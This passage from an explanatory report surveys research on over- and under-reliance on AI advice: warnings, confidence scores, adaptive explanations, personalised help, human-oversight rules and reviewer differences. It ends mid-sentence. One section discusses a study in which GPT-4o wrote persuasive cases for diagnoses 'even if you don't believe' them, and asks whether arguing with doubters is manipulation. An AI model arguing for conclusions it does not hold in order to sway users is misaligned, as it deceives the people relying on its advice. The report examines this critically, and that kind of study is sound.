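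In a separate experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots. A chatbot that correctly called a headline true raised people's trust in it by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Trust rose negligibly more when the chatbot shared the person's politics. For false headlines, shared politics made no clear difference.

People also followed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A chatbot from the other side can therefore still mislead people. Similarly, when University of Washington researchers had people make political decisions with help from ChatGPT, both Democrats and Republicans leaned towards the side the researchers had told the chatbot to favour.

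These results seem to conflict with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that perceived bias reduced persuasion by up to 28%. One explanation is that their participants read an explicit warning that the chatbot favoured the other party, while He and colleagues only listed the outlets it would use. People may also defend a belief about tax or immigration more strongly than their first impression of a headline. In both studies, though, the chatbot kept most of its influence when its politics appeared to differ from the user's.

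### Does party matter when the task isn't political?

Democrats have lost confidence in AI, but in early 2026 they used it more at work than Republicans did, mainly because of the kind of work they do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance after accounting for education, and it reversed after also accounting for occupation and industry.

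That also limits how far the learning loop described earlier could widen the gap. Democrats who stopped using AI would stop seeing it improve, but as a group they haven't stopped. Workers' expectations do seem to have split by party, though. By early 2026, the parties differed by 4.2 percentage points in the share of workers who thought AI might displace them, whereas a year earlier there had been no clear difference.

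*Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) summarises six studies of recommendations for films, music and recipes, with more than 1,500 participants in total. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI recommendations that they believed reflected their own past choices. The gap disappeared when the recommendations departed from participants' usual tastes. The researchers attributed the gap to conservatives' stronger preference for consistency rather than to greater trust in AI. Accepting more of these recommendations also isn't over-reliance, because there is no right answer to which song someone should play.

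Party affiliation can affect how people use advice from others, even when the subject isn't political. In an experiment reported in *Sincere or motivated?* (Zhang and Rand, 2023), participants earned money for judging the accuracy of non-political headlines. Democrats were less swayed by accurate information from Republicans than by the same information from fellow Democrats, while Republicans showed no such bias. People might react similarly to an AI system they associate with a party.

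Without such an association, any effect of party on reliance is probably tiny. By the rough calculation used earlier for education, a 12-point gap in confidence between the parties would account for about 0.3% of the variation in how often people follow AI advice. None of these studies counted how often each party's supporters accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice in a non-political task, so it is unknown which party's supporters make these mistakes more often, if either does.

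## Can warnings and explanations help both groups at once?

Warning people that ChatGPT was politically slanted made them reject more of what it told them, even though the information was correct. Any measure that only makes people more cautious reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. To help both people who trust AI too much and people who trust it too little, a measure has to make wrong advice easier to recognise, or the system has to treat users differently. Researchers have had some success with both approaches, but mostly in experiments where they knew the right answers in advance.

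### More caution or better judgement

Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A general warning makes people slower to accept advice, but it doesn't help them identify which advice is wrong.

Suppose two users each receive 100 pieces of advice that contradict their first answers, and half of the advice is right. They are equally good at telling right advice from wrong (d′ = 1). The trusting user accepts 89% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, while the sceptical user accepts 40% of the right advice and 11% of the wrong advice. Each makes about 35 errors.

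| | Trusting user's errors | Sceptical user's errors |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 35 | 35 |
| A warning that makes both more cautious | 31 | 41 |
| A nudge towards caution for the trusting user and towards acceptance for the sceptical user | 31 | 31 |
| Information that raises both users' d′ to 1.5 | 28 | 28 |

The warning and the nudges move each user's threshold by the same distance (0.5 on the d′ scale). With the warning, the trusting user accepts about ten fewer pieces of wrong advice but rejects six more pieces of right advice, so she makes about four fewer errors overall. The sceptical user makes five or six more errors with the warning than without it.

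These results depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, the warning would increase errors for the trusting user too, from about 15 to about 24.

### Telling everyone to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether an instruction to stay sceptical helps people use AI advice. Their 131 participants each sorted 216 images into two categories. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out. In a later session, they sorted the same images again with advice from a mock AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at the beginning and end of that session, but its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% in the middle.

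Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but made some mistakes. They told one group that these mistakes could be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting them. They also advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

When the advice contradicted their earlier answers, people in the cautioned group switched to 34.3% of the wrong advice and 74.4% of the right advice. The other group switched to 34.8% and 74.0%. The instruction therefore made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice.

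A more detailed analysis found that correct advice improved the cautioned group's performance slightly less than the other group's, while wrong advice harmed both about equally. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the discussion section reports no overall change and "a small tendency to worsen". The weaker conclusion fits the switching rates better. The instruction helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

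Participants who reported more trust in the AI gained more from right advice (r = 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (r = −0.39). Trust therefore seems to shift people's threshold for accepting any advice, right or wrong, much as a warning is supposed to.

Companies put similar disclaimers on their chatbots. A single instruction at the start may be too easy to forget. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. But a more effective warning could also do more harm to people who already reject too much of an AI's advice.

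### Confidence scores

A confidence score tells users how likely the AI is to be right about a particular case. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of answers with a score of 90% are right. Unlike a general warning, a calibrated score can help trusting and sceptical users at once.

Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with a user. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence score of 90% and the other 40 a score of 40%. A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong would make 30 errors by accepting every answer and 70 by rejecting every answer. If the scores match the AI's actual accuracy, she would make only 22 errors by accepting just the high-scoring answers. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, she would make 46 errors that way, so she would do better to accept every answer.

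*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested calibrated and badly calibrated confidence scores with 184 people who solved logic puzzles. Calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%, and badly calibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong advice that came with high confidence and reject right advice that came with low confidence, so badly calibrated scores encouraged both errors.

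Trust still affects how people use advice, though, even when the scores are good. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* saw calibrated scores beside every diagnosis but still accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and rejected more correct ones when it was low.

An AI's confidence can also be useless in the cases where people need it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a small OpenAI model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers about deception from its wrong ones.

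In another test, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The explanations helped people accept right answers but didn't clearly help them catch wrong ones. Participants also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

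### Withholding advice that may be wrong

An AI could also withhold its estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients whose breathing had failed because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They handled three cases alone, then six with an AI that estimated how likely each condition was. For some clinicians, the AI hid its wrong estimates and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

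The table covers only the conditions that the AI got wrong or, in a small share of cases, withheld by mistake:

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's estimate withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong estimates, and 11 percentage points more often than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. They compared each AI condition with no AI but reported no test of the difference between 50% and 55% accuracy, so the improvement is uncertain.

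Clinicians had to confirm that they understood a withheld estimate was not evidence for or against a condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily.

This was an easy test of withholding, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide. They hid every wrong estimate, and only 11% of the hidden estimates were right. A hospital would have to use the AI's own uncertainty to decide, so it would probably show some wrong estimates and hide more of the right ones.

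The same rule also seemed to help some clinicians more than others. Wrong estimates lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 percentage points, and withholding the estimates recovered 13 of those points. Physicians lost 10 points and recovered only 2. The study was too small to test these differences properly.

### Changing the help as trust changes

If the same measure affects people differently, a system could adapt to each user. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested an AI that changed what it displayed as people's trust rose and fell. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what the AI showed them for the next decision.

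Lay people answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. Working alone, lay people got 67% right and doctors 74%, compared with 71% for the AI. Another version of the science task used an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time.

As described earlier, people over-relied on the AI more when their trust was high and under-relied on it more when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct these errors with two kinds of explanation.

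When someone rated their trust below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation, a few sentences in favour of its answer. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with reasons its answer might be wrong. For example, it diagnosed a hoarse child with laryngitis but pointed out that pain near one tonsil could suggest tonsillitis.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
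|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | Fell by 13–31% | – |
| Over-reliance | – | Fell by 10–23% |
| Both error rates added together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the task and include only decisions people made when their trust was low or high. The combined error rate is the most important row. If the supporting explanations had just made doubters accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, under-reliance would have fallen but over-reliance would have risen.

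Explanations worked less well when the AI always showed them. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall and increased under-reliance among low-trust lay people who used the calibrated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped believing them. Always showing counter-explanations also helped less than showing them occasionally, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Showing supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust worked better than either one alone in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

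They also tested ten-second delays, using only the science questions with the calibrated AI. A forced pause before people gave their final answer reduced errors when trust was high. When trust was low, the AI displayed "The AI is thinking..." before giving its answer, which didn't help. The message was false, since the AI did no extra processing, and it gave doubters no new reason to accept the advice.

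### How far to believe these results

Each condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and many rarely reported very high or very low trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error rates for each person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to measure even one of the errors. A few unusual participants could therefore have strongly affected the results.

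The comparison also has a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random but compared only the decisions made at low or high trust. The explanations may have changed people's trust, and so changed which decisions were compared. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem, and in that comparison the adaptive explanations still generally helped, though by less.

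The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait. No condition used the wait alone when trust was low, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time to think.

The main experiments used a simulated AI. A weighted random draw determined whether each answer was right, so the AI could give contradictory answers on nearly identical cases. A smaller test, with 30 people in each group, used Llama 3.1, a real language model, instead. Adaptive explanations reduced under-reliance from 65% to 44% when trust was low, and over-reliance from 56% to 42% when trust was high. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on the simulation.

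However, high trust isn't always excessive. The doctors had good reason to question the AI because they were about as accurate as it was. But suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 disagreements and a user accepts all its advice. If counter-explanations led her to reject ten pieces of advice at random, her errors would rise from 5 to about 14. An adaptive system should therefore compare a user's trust with how reliable the AI is for that person and task, as Srinivasan and Thomason suggest.

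### Finding over-reliers with planted mistakes

A system can also adapt to what people do, without asking how much they trust it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's over-reliance rates stayed stable during a session but had little to do with personality. This suggests that a short test could identify over-reliers better than a questionnaire.

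Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, built a test to identify people who over-rely on AI. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as they could by solving logic puzzles, a few of which came with deliberately wrong AI advice. After two of these few puzzles, the researchers could tell with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more over-reliant half of the participants. This figure may be too high, because the over-reliance rate they were predicting was apparently calculated partly from the same puzzles.

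In a second experiment, 526 people answered two probe questions and then received AI help under one of four policies. The personalised policy hid the AI's advice from over-reliers when the AI was uncertain. Everyone else always saw the advice, usually before they answered, but on easy puzzles where the AI was certain they had to give a first answer before seeing it. The table gives each group's accuracy in percentage points above or below the AI's own:

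| Policy | Over-reliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 |
| Each group gets the other's rules | −3 | +8 |
| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix of help | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the personalised policy than with any of the others. For everyone else, the differences between policies could be due to chance, and the personalised policy brought no significant gain overall.

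Even the over-reliers' gain may not have required personalisation, because giving everyone the over-reliers' rules might have worked at least as well. The researchers had made the AI uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so hiding uncertain advice meant hiding wrong advice. When the more careful group got the over-reliers' rules, they did at least as well as with their own, worked faster (40 seconds per puzzle compared with 51) and rated the AI as more helpful.

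The help people received also changed how they behaved. Under the personalised policy, the more careful group followed 41% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 18% under the random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the random mix taught people to check the AI's answers. Under the personalised policy, some learned to check, but others ignored the AI or followed it uncritically. A label based on two questions can therefore become outdated within 20 minutes, partly because of the help chosen using that label.

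The probe questions also find only over-reliers, because someone who rejects all advice passes them as easily as someone who can tell correct advice from incorrect. To find under-reliers, a system would need probes with correct advice that people are likely to doubt.

### Learning which help works for whom

A more ambitious approach is to let the system find out by trial and error what helps each person. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that chooses between forms of help, such as an AI's answer, a summary of other people's answers or no help at all. For each new case x and person h, it looks for

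Best help = the form a with the lowest r(a, x, h)

where r is the estimated chance that the person will get the case wrong with that help. Modiste starts with an estimate of 50% for every form of help and updates it after each answer. In its more successful version, it looks up the most similar cases that the person has already handled with each form of help and calculates the share they got wrong. If someone has answered three of four similar maths questions correctly alone but only two of four with the AI, Modiste will tend to hide the AI on the next one. It also sometimes tries forms of help it knows little about, because otherwise early bad luck could rule out something useful.

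The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people. In an animal-recognition task, it clearly outperformed every fixed policy, including one learned from other users. But each condition had only five people. The researchers had also blurred some animals for the AI and others for the human advisers, so the best help depended largely on the animal, and we can learn little from this result about differences between people.

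The other task was a better test of personalisation, because people naturally knew more about some subjects than others. They answered questions on biology, computer science, foreign policy and elementary maths, with or without a language model's answers. Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answers, because most people did better when they saw those answers. But it learned to hide the model's answers from some people who were good at maths, a subject in which the model was weak.

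Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes two larger experiments by Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya, in which 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. A system decided whether to give each person a full recommendation, part of an explanation or no answer, based on their skill, how much they enjoyed thinking hard and how confident the AI was. People made more accurate decisions with this system than with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Some of that gain could come from adapting to the AI's confidence, which would help even if all users were alike.

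Srinivasan and Thomason object that Modiste assumes people will keep responding to each form of help the same way, although their trust changes as they use it. The results from the alien puzzles support this objection, since the help people saw early changed how they used the AI later.

### Can a system tell how much someone trusts it?

Adaptive explanations depend on knowing how much a user trusts the AI, which is hard to infer from behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust, based on information such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated with people's own ratings of their trust at between 0.25 and 0.51. In detecting moments of low or high trust, no method scored above about 0.5 on F1, where 1 is perfect. A method with a score of 0.5 might miss half of those moments and raise one false alarm for each one it finds.

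False alarms matter because the wrong kind of help can do harm. For example, a supporting explanation could make someone who already over-trusts the AI even more likely to accept its mistakes.

The system can ask users to rate their trust, though few doctors would want to do this after every patient. The rating itself doesn't seem to distort behaviour, since in a check with the science questions, people who rated their trust after every question relied on the AI about as well as people who didn't.

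People's trust ratings can also be misleading. In Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment, reported trust fell when the advice got worse and didn't recover after the advice improved, but people performed as well with the improved advice as they had before it got worse. A system guided by their ratings might have kept encouraging people to use advice they were already using.

Planting mistakes in the AI's output makes self-reports unnecessary, and airport security already tests baggage screeners this way. In a hospital, the system would have to reveal each planted mistake before it affected a patient, and staff might trust the AI less once they knew about the practice.

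A harder problem is that most of these systems must be given the right answer soon after each decision. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that this is usually impossible outside an experiment.

### Is it manipulation to argue with doubters?

A system that offers extra arguments to people who distrust it may be manipulating them. The method in *Adjust for Trust* adds to this worry because the researchers asked GPT-4o, another language model, to write a convincing case for each possible diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was correct. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come with an argument written to be just as persuasive as one for the correct diagnosis.

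Conversation may increase the risk of over-reliance, because a chatbot can keep answering a user's objections. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that conversations can improve appropriate reliance compared with fixed explanations, but can also lead users to over-rely on the AI when it is wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason reply that the explanations are meant to make people think more carefully, and they oppose using the method to misrepresent what an AI believes. Their results partly support them, since the sum of the two error rates fell. The test with Llama 3.1 used explanations that the model had produced while working out its answers, so the benefit doesn't depend on making up arguments for a conclusion chosen in advance.

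A company that controls the system and profits when people accept its advice could still keep the explanations that support the advice and drop those that argue against it. To detect this, an outside tester could measure how often low-trust users accept right and wrong advice, with and without the explanations. If the explanations lead users to accept more of both but don't help them tell right advice from wrong, they are only persuading users.

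Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. This would make the practice more honest, but they didn't test whether the explanations still work when users know why they are seeing them.

### Is it fair to treat users differently?

Personalisation can also mean that two people with the same case see different information. In the alien experiment, one participant could see AI advice that the system hid from another because of their answers to two earlier questions. In a hospital, a patient's treatment might then depend on how the system had classified the doctor. Even at 92% accuracy, it would put 8 in every 100 doctors in the wrong group. If those errors were more common among older doctors, the system would treat doctors unequally by age, even if its designers had never used age as a factor.

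But giving everyone the same help may also put some users at a disadvantage. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld AI estimates, clinicians who had never used such tools missed treatments at a rate 13 percentage points higher than without AI. For clinicians who had used them, the rate was 2 points higher. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians with AI experience were also more likely to be older, male and physicians.

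A system that classifies people by their behavior can also retest them and let them challenge their classification. It could let anyone ask to see hidden advice, though the people most likely to over-rely on it might ask every time.

A forced pause raises fewer objections than hidden advice, because it takes only ten seconds and gives everyone the same information. But it addresses only over-reliance, and judging by the "thinking" message, delay alone may not do much for people who trust an AI too little.

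## What goes wrong when oversight rules assume that all reviewers are alike?

Laws and policies often try to make AI safer through human oversight, in which a person reviews AI output and can correct or stop it. Three prominent texts warn that reviewers may accept too much, but none mentions reviewers who reject too much. A rule aimed at reviewers who accept too much can do nothing about the errors of those who reject too much, or make them worse, and an office's average results may not reveal the problem.

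### What the rules say

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*) covers oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, to override it, and to bear in mind that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

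Making reviewers aware of over-trust may not reduce it much. In the image-sorting experiment described earlier, telling people to stay sceptical of an AI hardly affected how often they accepted its wrong advice.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the July amendments, employers must also support their staff's AI literacy but need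 not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States developed, asks states, without legally binding them, to train personnel to understand what AI systems can and can't do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) define automation bias as over-trusting a machine and reflexively agreeing with it. Steene helped develop the declaration.

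The United Nations text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a draft by government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 18 December version, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The May version had "detect, correct or mitigate" instead, a change listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The earlier wording was arguably better, since detecting automation bias means checking how particular people behave. The draft isn't law either. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

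Under all three texts, people should understand a system's capabilities as well as its limitations, so a careful employer or army could train staff to avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the texts mention only over-reliance, and an inspector is more likely to ask about that.

This emphasis is partly justified. The weapons in the UN draft can select and attack targets without a human stepping in, so their operators have less advice to reject. And a rule should push reviewers towards caution where accepting a mistake does far more harm than rejecting a correct output. That argument is weaker for AI that screens loan applications or medical scans, where rejecting a correct output can also do serious harm.

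### Two reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Suppose an office's AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The office divides them at random between two reviewers, and each gets 50 wrong outputs and 450 right ones. One reviewer approves everything, and the other, a sceptic, rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 40% of the right ones.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|
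| Approver | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 |
| Sceptic | 40 of 50 | 180 of 450 |
| Office as a whole | 40 of 100 (40%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |

The office would report that its reviewers catch 40% of errors and discard 20% of good outputs, but these are averages that match no actual reviewer. If the outputs are decisions to grant a benefit, an eligible person's risk of wrongful refusal depends on which reviewer happens to get the case. The risk is zero with the approver and 40% with the sceptic.

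Now suppose the office trains both reviewers to beware of automation bias. The approver carries on as before, but the sceptic becomes more cautious and rejects 90% of wrong outputs. If her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones stays the same, she will also reject about 57% of right ones. The training appears to have worked because the office now catches 45 errors instead of 40, but it also discards about 258 good outputs instead of 180.

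Which reviewer does more harm depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a discarded good output. The approver makes 50 mistakes, all of them missed errors. Before the training, the sceptic makes 190 mistakes, missing 10 errors and discarding 180 good outputs. Since she misses 40 fewer errors than he does, she does less harm overall only if missing an error is more than 4.5 times as bad as discarding a good output (180 ÷ 40). That may be true in a hospital or an army. But if the office doesn't want her level of caution, it could get the same result as the approver's reviews by letting the outputs through unreviewed, and save his salary.

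### Why a second reviewer may add nothing

An obvious response is to have both people review every output. Article 14 requires something like this for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". (The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.)

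If the office accepts only outputs that both reviewers approve, the sceptic alone determines the result, and the office catches 80 of the 100 errors but discards 360 of the 900 good outputs. If approval from either reviewer is enough, the office accepts every output, including all 100 errors, because the approver approves everything.

A manager who knew only the average rejection rates might assume that two reviewers each reject 40% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both would approve a wrong output would then be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so she would expect a rule requiring both approvals to catch 64% of wrong outputs.

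| Rule | Expected from the averages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for each output | 40% caught, 20% discarded | 40% caught, 20% discarded |
| Both must approve | 64% caught, 36% discarded | 80% caught, 40% discarded |
| Either can approve | 16% caught, 4% discarded | 0% caught, 0% discarded |

A second reviewer helps if both people exercise judgement and make different mistakes. Two sceptics whose mistakes were unrelated, and who discarded an output only when both rejected it, would catch 64% of errors and discard 16% of good outputs. Both figures are better than the original office's. Two people often find the same cases hard, so the real gain would be smaller. "Separately" may therefore be the most useful word in the rule for biometric matches, because a second reviewer who has seen the first verdict can simply agree with it.

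### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence about differences between reviewers comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges must by law release most defendants while minimising the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In many places an algorithm predicts that risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override the recommendation.

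*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better.

Measuring this was difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues explain in the 2023 version of the paper that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendant that stricter judges detain. The researchers used the records of how those defendants behaved to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants the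 same way, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

In the 2023 version, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance in choosing when to override it.

The skilled judges would be hard to identify from their backgrounds or how often they overrode the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for similar-looking defendants. Their experience, politics and demographics were also similar. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. So a court could easily calculate a judge's override rate, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether the overrides were any good. Rejection rates didn't show which of the radiologists described earlier were using the AI well, either.

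The skilled judges seem to differ from the others in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting money bail, while less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

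Any uniform rule would be wrong for some of these judges. A ban on overrides would stop most of them from making things worse, but it would also stop the best 10% from improving on the algorithm. A campaign against automation bias would presumably encourage more overrides, and most of these judges already chose their overrides badly. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct oversight policy, because a policy's effect depends on how well the people it governs predict.

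The study covers one city and one algorithm, and it measures success by misconduct. Because it holds each judge's release rate fixed, it can't show whether judges released too many people or too few.

Differences between judges can also lead to unequal treatment. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges varied in how far they followed an algorithm's recommendations. As a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often they got lenient bail, even among those with the same risk score. This could happen without any judge treating two defendants differently. If the approver in the earlier example served one town and the sceptic another, residents of the two towns would get different results from the same AI.

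### Officials, recruiters and programmers

The same reviewer can also accept advice about one group of people and reject similar advice about another. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

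But they didn't find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory effects. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to unequal treatment. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of officials from before the scandal. None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert, so the bias named in the legal texts didn't appear in that form.

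If selective adherence occurs elsewhere, even separate error rates for each reviewer could mislead. A reviewer who rejects 10% of wrong advice against members of a minority and 70% of wrong advice against everyone else will average 40% if she sees equal amounts of both. Judged by that average, she would look like a moderate reviewer of both groups.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested whether professionals would correct an unfair AI. It asked 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that treated applicants unequally as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the unequal treatment.

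The fair AI led to decisions that were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. Reviewers therefore needed to reject more of the unfair AI's advice, while some needed to accept more of the fair AI's. A warning about automation bias would help only with the unfair AI. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Some apparently poor judgement may come from people doing what they think their employer wants.

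Programmers who supervise AI agents show why one review procedure can fit some reviewers better than others. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

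The experienced users look careless if judged by approvals alone, but more vigilant if judged by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. Part of the difference in interruptions may arise because someone who must approve each action can refuse a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before becoming experienced. The figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified or how many mistakes got through. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can supervise agents without approving each step.

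A rule that made everyone approve each action individually would probably change little for new users, who mostly do so already. It would force experienced users back to a method they had abandoned, perhaps for good reason, and some might start clicking "approve" without reading.

### Recording a judgement first

An organisation can't correct reviewers who err in opposite directions until it knows who trusts the AI too much and who trusts it too little. It can find out by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as participants do in many of the experiments described earlier. If the organisation later learns the right answers, it can calculate each reviewer's over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

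Requiring reviewers to record a first judgement before they see the AI's answer has a serious drawback, because it may make sceptics more stubborn. Estimates by Berger and colleagues suggest that people who have already committed to an answer are less willing to accept a correction from an AI. The requirement should help more with approvers, because it makes them think about the case before the AI can influence them, although a hurried reviewer can always type in a guess.

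Asking reviewers for a first judgement also takes time, and for some work it makes little sense. A radiologist can note whether she sees a clot, but a programmer can't write 2,000 lines of code just to compare them with the AI's. A quicker version would ask for a first judgement on one in 20 cases, chosen at random. If people treat those cases like the others, this would show how each person behaves while leaving most of the work unchanged.

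The record could also frighten people into agreeing with the AI. A doctor whose notes show that she first suspected cancer and then accepted the AI's all-clear may have to explain herself if the patient turns out to be ill. A doctor who overrode a correct AI may have to explain herself too. If courts and managers blame doctors more for overriding a correct AI than for accepting a wrong one, the safest course for a doctor is to follow the AI.

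### How many test cases a reliable rate needs

An organisation can also give reviewers test cases whose right answers it already knows. The AI's output must be wrong in some cases, to show how many errors each reviewer catches, and right in others, to show how many good outputs each reviewer discards.

A reliable rate needs more tests than most organisations would expect. If a reviewer's true rate is p and the acceptable margin of error is m, then for 95% confidence

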